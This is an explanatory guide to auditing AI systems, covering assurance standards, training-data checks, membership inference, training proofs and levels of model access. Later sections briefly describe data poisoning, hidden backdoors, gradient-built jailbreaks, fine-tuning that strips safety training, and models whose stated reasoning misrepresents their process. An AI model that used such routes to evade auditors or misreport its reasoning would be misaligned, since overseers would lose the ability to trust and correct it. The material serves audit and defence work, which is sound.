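# Auditing AI systems: how data, models and results are verified from inside and outside

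## What an AI audit is and how one is carried out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The criteria may be the requirements of a law or technical standard, or a company's claim about its own product, and the auditor reports how far the evidence shows they are met. Most of the vocabulary and procedure comes from older fields, chiefly the auditing of company accounts and industrial quality management. Lenders and employers now use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, but the people affected can seldom inspect these systems themselves, and neither can most regulators or insurers.

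The International Organization for Standardization's general handbook, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging it against criteria. An engineer who tries out a chatbot for an afternoon is not being systematic, and a team that grades its own model is not independent. For an audit, an expert who gives an opinion must also record the grounds for it so that another expert can check them.

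The auditee is the organisation under audit, which may be the developer that builds the system or the deployer that uses it. A finding is a documented gap between what the criteria require and what the auditor observed, although ISO also uses the term for a documented match.

### Audits, tests and certificates

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model does, such as how many tax questions it answers correctly. Auditors use evaluations as evidence, but they can conclude little from a score until someone has set a passing score and shown that the test resembles the model's real use.

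In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its faults. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers weren't skilled enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the value of red-teaming depends on the attackers' skill. Their paper proposes a way to audit the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Monitoring, the continuous observation of a system while people use it, can alert an auditor to a change, but somebody still has to judge whether the change matters.

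Certification is a formal statement by a certification body that an organisation or product meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit, so its value depends on what that audit covered. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A certificate under that standard shows that an organisation has suitable policies, risk management and documentation, but not how any particular AI system performs. A company with excellent paperwork can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. The distinction is sound, though Brown's firm sells audits of system behaviour and so has an interest in drawing it.

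*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for a check of a system's outcomes after deployment, and "assurance" for a wider review that also covers the system's development. Brundage and colleagues call both auditing. The wider sense is more practical, because an auditor who finds a bad outcome will usually want to know which decision produced it. "Assurance" can then mean only the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it.

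### Data, model and results

An auditor can examine the data that went into a system, the trained model, and the results once the system is in use. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) divides the subject into data, model and deployment, and gives an invented example that shows why an auditor may need to examine all three. An insurance agency begins to set premiums with an AI system and advertises "the fairest rates possible". After customers complain, an auditor creates a set of test applications and finds that residents of certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes.

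The fault is in the training records, which date from a time when the districts with higher quotes had unusually many young drivers and therefore more reported accidents. To find it, the auditor has to check how old the data is. The quotes alone do not establish a fault, because some districts really do have more accidents. Inspecting the model would not help much, since it may have learned the pattern in the records accurately.

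### The parties to an audit

Accountants already have rules for checking things other than company accounts. The main standard is ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2013). An "engagement" is a commissioned piece of work. The standard is still in use, and narrow amendments on the work of outside experts (IAASB, 2026) apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

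ISAE 3000 distinguishes five roles. For a retailer whose chatbot answers customers, they might fall out as follows:

- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. Here it is the retailer.
- The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria and produces a result. This could be the retailer's own data team or a specialist testing firm.
- The engaging party commissions the work and agrees its terms. It may be the retailer, a regulator or a large business customer.
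- The practitioner is the auditor, who gathers evidence and issues the conclusion.
- The intended users are the people who rely on the report, such as the retailer's board and its insurer.

One organisation can hold several roles. A company that tests its own chatbot, writes up the results and hires an auditor to check them is the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party. The IAASB does not allow the practitioner to be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party may be an intended user, but ordinarily not the only one.

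Audits differ in who does the measuring. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone else measures and the auditor checks whether the reported result is free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to its readers. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. An auditor who only attests to a company's figures starts from the company's choice of tests, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and thresholds.

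ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation checks itself or pays someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another body with an interest in the organisation checks it, as when a bank audits the supplier of its credit model. In a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certification firm or regulator does the checking. Insiders tend to have easier access to a system, but their findings carry less credibility than those of outsiders.

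Writers on AI use the phrase "third party" in different senses. Farley and Lansang use it for researchers who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and call a hired outsider an external auditor. Kim and colleagues use it for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

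Engagement risk is the accountants' term for the chance that an auditor passes a claim that is materially wrong. The level of assurance depends on how far the auditor has reduced this risk. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces it to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form, that the system meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states a conclusion in negative form, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

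The two sentences sound alike, but they require very different amounts of work from the auditor. For limited assurance, an auditor may examine fewer items and rely more on questions to staff. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must assess the design of the relevant internal controls and confirm, by more than questions to staff, that the organisation has put them in place. The IAASB requires every limited assurance report to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Even in a limited engagement, an auditor who finds evidence of a material misstatement must pursue it until they can confirm it or judge it unlikely.

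Brundage and colleagues extend this scale to four levels for frontier developers. At the lowest, called limited assurance, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At the second level, which costs perhaps $1 million or more, the auditor works for months and relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by reproducing some of the company's own evaluations. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. The top two levels address deception through continuous access to the company's systems and records. In January 2026,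 Brundage and colleagues judged the third level at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible for the time being.

### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and client first agree on the scope of the audit, including which system, version and configuration it covers, for which users and over what period. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must put the terms in writing. The auditor must also decline the job if the client has narrowed the scope so much that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, unless the law requires the audit. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors widen the scope during the audit, because important problems may become visible only once the work has begun.

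An audit also needs criteria, which the IAASB requires to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. Financial auditors can use reporting rules that the whole profession accepts, but AI auditors usually have to develop criteria for each audit and defend them. Brown reports that when the EU's Digital Services Act required very large online platforms to be audited at the level of reasonable assurance, audit firms coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had documented its systems. He says they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to devise its own. Brown's firm had campaigned for the use of ISAE 3000 in these audits, which gives him a reason to blame the missing criteria rather than the standard, but his explanation fits the facts he reports.

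Auditors can't check everything, so they spend their time where the claim is most likely to be wrong and where an error would do the most damage. With a hiring tool, the auditor might concentrate on a group of applicants who are scarce in the training data. The plan is provisional, and in a reasonable assurance engagement the auditor must revise it if later evidence contradicts the first risk assessment.

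An auditor uses documents to learn what the organisation meant to do, interviews to learn how staff work in practice, logs to see what the system did, and re-run tests to check whether reported results can be reproduced. The most useful findings often come from comparing these sources, as when the release checklist is complete but staff describe a rushed launch. The auditor also asks the auditee to state in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, and weighs that statement against the rest of the evidence.

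Kim and colleagues tried out a set of tools for this stage, including a rubric of good practice and separate interview questions for each group involved, from leaders to the people the system affects. They used these tools to audit a document-tagging system in a large private firm and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. The researchers ran both trials themselves, so the trials show that the method is workable but not that it is better than another.

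All of this depends on having records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, and they distinguish it from explainability. A model whose inner workings nobody can explain may still be auditable if its developer has kept logs, data records and documentation. Auditors work from samples of a system's outputs, and an AI system may give different answers to the same question on different runs. Brown notes that the profession has not agreed on how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

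After gathering the evidence, the auditor compares it with the criteria, including any evidence that contradicts the findings, and decides whether the gaps are material, individually or together. The auditee should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft findings and supply missing context. Brundage and colleagues want this to happen only at defined points, with the company's responses on record, so that the company can't use corrections to negotiate the verdict. If a disagreement remains, ISO advises the auditor to report it.

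The conclusion can take four forms. An unmodified conclusion means that the auditor found the criteria met in all material respects or, for limited assurance, found nothing to suggest otherwise. A qualified conclusion makes an exception for a stated matter. An adverse conclusion means that the failings are so large and widespread that the auditor rejects the claim. A disclaimer means that the auditor had too little evidence to reach any conclusion, so it does not amount to approval. The report also gives the scope, the criteria, the level of assurance and a summary of the work.

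In the last stage, follow-up, someone checks whether the auditee has fixed the problems. In Farley and Lansang's insurance example, the auditor also writes the repair plan. This is convenient, but the auditor would be judging its own advice at the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep assurance and consulting strictly separate.

### A worked example

Suppose the retailer announces: "Our model is safe for customer service." Nobody can audit that sentence as it stands, because it leaves open which harms count and how rare they must be. (The example and its figures are invented.)

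The auditor starts with harms that a customer service chatbot could plausibly cause, such as misstating the refund terms or revealing one customer's order to another. These lead to two criteria. In each language that the retailer serves, fewer than 1 in 100 conversations about refunds may contain a misstatement of the published refund terms. The chatbot must also be unable to retrieve any orders except those of the customer who is logged in. Two reviewers could apply these criteria and agree, and a customer could understand them. But they leave out other harms, such as abusive replies and dangerous product advice, so the auditor either adds criteria for those or keeps the word "safe" out of the conclusion.

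For the refund criterion, the auditor needs the published terms, the chatbot's settings and the logs of real conversations. The auditor draws 3,000 refund conversations at random from September, and reviewers compare each answer with the terms. They find 18 errors, a rate of 0.6%. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.9%. That would be low enough to pass overall, but the criterion applies to each language separately. The chatbot fails it in Spanish, where 9 of the 300 conversations contained errors, a rate of 3%, compared with 0.3% for the 2,700 conversations in English.

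Tests alone are weaker evidence for the privacy criterion. If a red team made 2,000 attempts to extract another customer's order and all failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 0.15% of the time, but a determined attacker would try other kinds. It is better to inspect the order-lookup software and establish whether it blocks every request for someone else's order, whatever query the model sends. The attacks then test that control.

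If the control holds, a reasonable assurance conclusion might be that the chatbot, in the version and configuration that ran in September, met both criteria in all material respects, except in refund conversations in Spanish. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor would report finding nothing to suggest otherwise, with the same exception. The auditor would have to judge whether to call this a qualified or an adverse conclusion. Spanish accounts for a tenth of the sample here, but if most customers used it, an adverse conclusion would be more likely. Either way, the audit would not entitle the retailer to repeat its original claim.

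### Expiry, and mistaking a part for the whole

If the retailer switches to a newer model in October, the conclusion still holds for September but is of little use to anyone who talks to the chatbot in November. Financial auditors mostly avoid this problem because accounts cover a period that has already ended. Under ISAE 3000, auditors must respond if they later learn of facts that would have changed the report, but they have no duty to carry out further checks after the report's date.

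That rule suits AI systems badly. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower status when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year and new releases as they happen, while automated monitoring would cover the system's day-to-day behaviour. However, there is no consensus on how large a change must be to count as material and trigger a new audit. If every small update counted, no conclusion would last, but with a loose threshold a system could change a great deal while an old report still applied.

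A conclusion can also be correct and up to date but still mislead readers who take a verdict on one part for a verdict on the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it arises. An auditor may examine a company's flagship product but miss a riskier internal version. The model may be the one the auditor tested, but with a new tool or a looser filter. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the harm when other software links many of its actions into a longer task. Finally, a public service may be well defended while the servers behind it are not, so a thief could copy the model and run it without its safeguards.

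Their remedy is to audit the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is reasonable, though expensive, for a frontier developer, but it would be excessive for the retailer's chatbot. The parts would also still need testing, because a reader may just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer from a management certificate that the system itself behaves well. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a cheaper safeguard, which is to list in the report the assumptions under which the part examined can stand for the rest. The retailer's report would list at least two: that the logs captured all the refund conversations in September, and that no other version of the chatbot was answering customers at the time.

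## Checking the data

A machine learning model learns most of its behaviour from examples, so a fault in a finished system often begins in its training data. Before a developer trains on a dataset, someone has collected, filtered, labelled and repackaged it, and several organisations may have been involved. The auditor checks each of these steps because an error made at one is often invisible in the finished file.

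Developers normally split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy. Auditors examine both, because faults in the training set make the model worse and faults in the test set make the accuracy measurement unreliable.

### Origin, consent and licence

The auditor first checks where the records came from and what the developer may do with them. For customer records, the auditor compares the present use with the notice customers saw or the consent they gave. People who let a shop record their calls for staff training have not obviously agreed to let it build a voice model with the recordings. For data from elsewhere, the auditor looks for a licence.

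Licences are hard to trace because many popular datasets are bundles of older ones. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. Developers use these collections for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adapts a general model to follow instructions or do a particular job. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on sharing sites and in papers, then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data, not just to the accompanying code. Where they found several, they applied the strictest terms.

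On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data, more than 70% of the licences were missing. After the team traced the licences, 30% were still missing, so more than half of the missing licences existed but had been lost along the way. Of the Hugging Face licences that the team checked, 66% were listed under a different category of use from the one the dataset's authors had chosen, often a more permissive one. A company that relied on the download page could easily have trained a commercial product on data meant only for research.

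These figures date from 2023 and rely on what dataset authors say about their own rights. Mahari and colleagues point out that authors who assembled a dataset from other people's text may have little copyright of their own to license. An auditor who has found the right licence therefore still has to check whether the dataset's authors were entitled to grant it. In the same survey, the datasets closed to commercial use held much of the material in less common languages, so a developer that drops them to comply with their licences may end up with a model that serves fewer people well.

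### Illegal material in scraped data

Some material is unlawful whatever its licence. LAION-5B is an index of links to more than five billion web images, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked the index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images, called hashes, with those of known abuse images, so that researchers did not have to view them. Thiel also used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates for outside organisations to verify. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

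The non-profit behind the index, also called LAION, withdrew it and checked it against more than 16 million hashes from child protection groups. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008, and calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The upper bound covers only images those groups already knew about, since matching hashes cannot detect new ones. LAION had filtered the data before its first release, and concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough.

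Consent is harder to screen for than illegality, because there is no list of people who object. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to lawful images that might expose private details about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every match.

Later checks found the same problem in other datasets. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a check of NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected were abusive or harmful material showing minors. The dataset had been downloadable since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it.

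Amazon screened its data before training, but a match is of limited use without a record of where the data came from. In 2025 the company sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected child sex abuse images to the US clearing house for such material. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, Amazon removed the images but could not say where they had come from. It had also deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The clearing house said it could do nothing with the reports.

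The reports also misled the public. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and that Amazon filed 380,000 of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Journalists and lawmakers took this to mean a surge in AI-generated images, although Amazon says that none of its reports involved such images. Auditors should therefore want each record to include its source address and collection date, so that someone can follow up a match.

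### Documentation and coverage

Such details often go unrecorded. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documenting their data as time-consuming and optional, and that documentation is especially weak for data from outside vendors. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires data governance, technical documentation and logging for systems it classes as high-risk. A common format for documenting data is the datasheet, which explains why a dataset was collected, what it contains, how it was processed and what it is suitable for.

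The auditor tests the datasheet by tracing a sample of records back to their sources to find material that should not be in the dataset. The auditor also traces a sample of source records forward into the dataset to find material that the developer has lost or filtered out, perhaps unintentionally.

Coverage is how well the data represent the people or cases the system will be used on. The insurance example showed how data can go out of date, but recent data can have gaps too. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) cite an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated the model's accuracy. They also cite pneumonia-detection models that were trained on one hospital's images and did worse on another's because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produce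 them.

An auditor can compare the share of each group in the dataset with its share among the expected users, then check whether each group is large enough to support a conclusion. Suppose a hospital alarm is tested on 10,000 patients, only 30 of whom are over 90. If the alarm is right for 27 of those 30, its measured accuracy in that group is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. Even if the alarm's overall accuracy is high, the hospital does not yet know whether it works for the oldest patients.

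### Wrong labels

In many datasets each record carries a label, the answer that the model is supposed to give, such as "cat" for a photograph or "repaid" for a loan. People or software assign these labels and make mistakes. (Accurate labels are no help if the developer has chosen the wrong quantity to predict.)

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten of the most widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged records whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five paid reviewers then examined each flagged record, except in the two largest datasets, where they examined a random sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five reviewers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.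 The researchers estimate an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a dataset of handwritten digits to about 10% for one of quick drawings. The true rates may be higher, since nobody reviewed the records that the algorithm did not flag.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports 2,916 label errors among 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, or nearly 6%. A majority of reviewers agreed on a single replacement label for 1,428 of these images. For most of the others, reviewers either disagreed or thought that both the original label and the suggested one applied. An auditor who reports a label error rate should separate plain mistakes from records with no single right answer, because only plain mistakes are simple to fix.

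Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models reproduced the mistakes more often than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of mislabelled images had been six percentage points higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company's own data is often messier than a public benchmark, so test scores on that data may favour the wrong model.

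An auditor can estimate the rate of labeling errors by checking a random sample. If reviewers relabel 400 randomly chosen records and find 12 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 3%. The standard formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about ±1.7 percentage points, but it is unreliable when there are few errors. The Wilson interval, which corrects for this, runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. To reduce the margin to half a percentage point, the auditor would need roughly 4,500 records.

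Suppose the developer claims that a new model is more accurate than the old one because it scores 92% rather than 91% on a test set of 10,000 records with this rate of label error. The difference is 100 records, while probably between 170 and 520 labels are wrong. The claim may still be correct, because the wrong labels may lower both models' scores equally. But the new model may also have gained its extra point by reproducing mistakes in the labels.

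The cheapest way to find out is to relabel only the records on which the two models gave different answers, since the rest cannot affect the difference. Say that there are only two possible labels, and that the new model scored alone on 400 records and the old model alone on 300. A gap of that size would pass an ordinary test of statistical significance. Reviewers then find that the old model was in fact right on 80 of the 400, and the new one on 20 of the 300. The corrected counts are 340 for the new model and 360 for the old, so the one-point gain has become a loss of 0.2 points. (The figures are invented.)

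### Leakage of answers into training

A test score is also worthless if the model has already had access to the answers. Leakage occurs when information that the model would not have in real use reaches it during training or testing, and it usually makes the score too high. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in 17 scientific fields that had reported the problem, affecting 294 studies in all. They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

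- The developer has not kept the training and test data apart. There may be no test set at all, or the same record may appear in both sets. More subtly, the developer may have used the whole dataset to fill in missing values or to choose which inputs to use.
- The model uses an input that it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
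- The test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. The test records may be older than the training records, come from the same patients or leave out difficult cases.

An auditor can search for duplicates, check that no patient appears in both the training and test data, and compare dates. For each input, someone who knows the field has to judge whether it would be available when the system makes its prediction.

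Much of this checking requires the code as well as the data. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in every one, such as missing values filled in from the training and test data together. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and an auditor who receives only a written description of a developer's methods could not find such errors either.

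By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had listed 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields. The list includes a review of research on law that found such pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. It is not a random sample of science, so it gives no overall rate, and an affected paper may still have reached a correct conclusion. Lyon (2024) describes one response, a set of 32 recommended practices from 19 researchers led by Narayanan and Kapoor. The two had earlier proposed a sheet of 21 questions about leakage for researchers to answer, although they admit that only others who can rerun the analysis can verify the answers.

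In language models trained on web text, the same fault is usually called contamination. Test questions and their answers circulate online, and a developer may collect them without knowing. An auditor with access to the training text can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but will miss reworded or translated questions. It is safer to write new questions after the developer has finished collecting data, and to keep them private.

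### Tampering

Data can change between the audit and the training run. LAION-5B stores links to images, so whoever controls a linked website can replace the image. LAION guarded against this by computing a hash of every image in early 2023. Anyone who downloads the images later can discard those that no longer match their hashes.

An auditor can hash the approved version of any dataset, and the developer can then show at training time that the hash is unchanged. This check reveals any later alteration, but not one made before the auditor arrived. It also does not show that the developer trained on the approved file and nothing else.

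### Testing for data from the outside

An author or newspaper that suspects a developer of using its work usually cannot see the training data. It may still learn something from the model's behaviour, because models tend to respond differently to text they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used this difference to test whether a given record had been in a model's training set. They had only black-box access, meaning that they could send inputs and read outputs but not inspect the model itself, and they trained a second model to recognise the difference in the first one's responses. They showed that such tests could work on models built with commercial services, including models trained on hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals something private.

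A developer can use membership inference to check how much its own model reveals about its training data. The developer knows which data it used, so it can count the test's mistakes. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this internal use from accusations by outsiders, which the model's owner may contest.

Outsiders have trouble proving an accusation because they cannot establish how often the test is wrong. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, set out the difficulty formally. Let T(f, x) be the test's score for model f on item x, and let S be the range of scores that the accuser treats as proof. The false positive rate is then

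FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x ].

To measure it, the accuser would have to retrain the model many times without the item. No outsider has the data or the money to do that with a large commercial model.

One substitute researchers have tried is to run the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model cannot have been trained on. But new articles differ from old ones in their dates and topics, so the test may only be distinguishing old text from new. Another substitute is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what else is on the web. Other sites may quote or discuss the article, and a model can learn the article's wording from them without training on the original.

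Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item, which gives an accused company an easy way to discredit the auditor. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that nine tests on fine-tuned models became much less accurate when the training text had been reworded without changing its meaning. They conclude that the tests alone cannot settle a copyright dispute.

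Researchers still propose new tools for membership inference. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) presents COPYCHECK as a practical way to audit the use of training data. The tool relies on signs of a model's uncertainty and judges whole files. A better signal may well make fewer mistakes, but it does not by itself answer Zhang and colleagues, because the accuser still has to show how the model would have behaved without the file. Auditors can reasonably use membership inference to decide where to look, but they should base a finding on stronger evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that when a US federal court ruled on training with books in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), it relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

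Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on an owner's data. One is a statistical watermark, which the owner adds to the data before publishing it and later tests the model for. Another is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The third kind is a canary, a random item that the owner plants in advance. A newspaper might add a random nine-digit number to each article, then later rank that number against others it could have drawn, by how strongly the model favours each. If the model never trained on the true number, that number is no more likely than the others to rank near the top, so the chance that it ranks among the first k of N is at most k/N. If it ranks first among 10,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 10,000. The guarantee holds only if the number was chosen at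 random, and the method can't help owners whose work is already in circulation without a canary.

### Proving what went into a model

A developer that wants outsiders to trust its account of the data can offer proof instead of waiting for an accusation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. (Proving which model answered a given question is a separate problem.)

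*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an earlier scheme, proof of learning. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and records which data it used between one checkpoint and the next. The verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the training on that data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof. The verifier must also check that the first checkpoint is untrained, since the developer could otherwise have trained the model on undeclared data beforehand.

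Such schemes require the developer to give the verifier extensive access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that under the protocol of Choi and colleagues the verifier must see the training data, the weights and the code. The protocol also does not suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data does not exist before training begins.

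Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the computation needed by recording every training step but repeating only a few. At each step, software on the developer's machines logs a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so the developer cannot add extra training between them. The software also picks about 1% of the steps at random and repeats them in full. If these repeats were the only check, a developer who falsified 100 steps would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of escaping detection. With 500 false steps, the chance would fall below 1%.

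In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system was nearly certain to detect changes to the data on the scale that earlier work had found sufficient for an effective attack. For the largest model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Frontier models are much larger than those tested. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a disguised program running on its own machines, which a well-resourced company might be able to do.

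Zero-knowledge proofs could offer more privacy because they use cryptography to let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of records from a given source. Liu and Sharma say such methods are usually too slow to be practical, and cite a system that needs up to a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters.

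Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer used. The labels could still be wrong and the licences missing.

### The limits of screening

Developers screen training data for harmful content, assuming that a model trained on acceptable records will behave acceptably. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

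In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more powerful in small models. An auditor therefore cannot judge whether contaminated records matter from their share of the dataset, and has to test the model that the developer trained on them.

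## Checking the model

A model trained on carefully documented data may still give wrong or harmful answers, so the auditor has to examine the model itself. How much the auditor can establish depends on access, meaning how much of the system the developer lets the auditor see and change.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of access an auditor may have, each of which supports different conclusions.

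| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | That a fault exists, or that a given set of tests did not find one |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, after a more efficient search |
| White-box | Read the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity, and train the model further | What the model could do after small changes, and sometimes which internal process causes a fault |
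| Records, or "outside-the-box" | Read the code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Whether the developer's methods were sound, and where a fault came from |

A developer may give an auditor all its records but only let them query the model, or give full access to the model but no records. If a hiring tool ranks women's applications lower, queries can expose the pattern. An auditor with the weights can look for the part of the model that responds to gender, and one with the records may discover that the developer trained the tool to imitate ten years of past hiring.

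### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they are likely to miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Auditors who see only the finished product also can't tell whether a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if a thief copies the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't help much either, because the explanation often does not match the process that produced the answer.

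With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would alter the output. The auditor can use them to construct an input that causes a failure instead of searching for one. Researchers used this method to compute attacks on an openly available model, and several of these were among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed commercial models from 2023. The auditor can also fine-tune the model briefly, which can reveal whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

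Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that internal evidence can support the conclusion that a model does not do something. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model does not adapt its answers to flatter conservative or liberal users. Queries can only produce examples in which it doesn't. But if a classifier based on the model's internal activity cannot distinguish the two groups of users, the model has apparently not kept that information and can hardly act on it. A poor classifier would also fail to distinguish them, however, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

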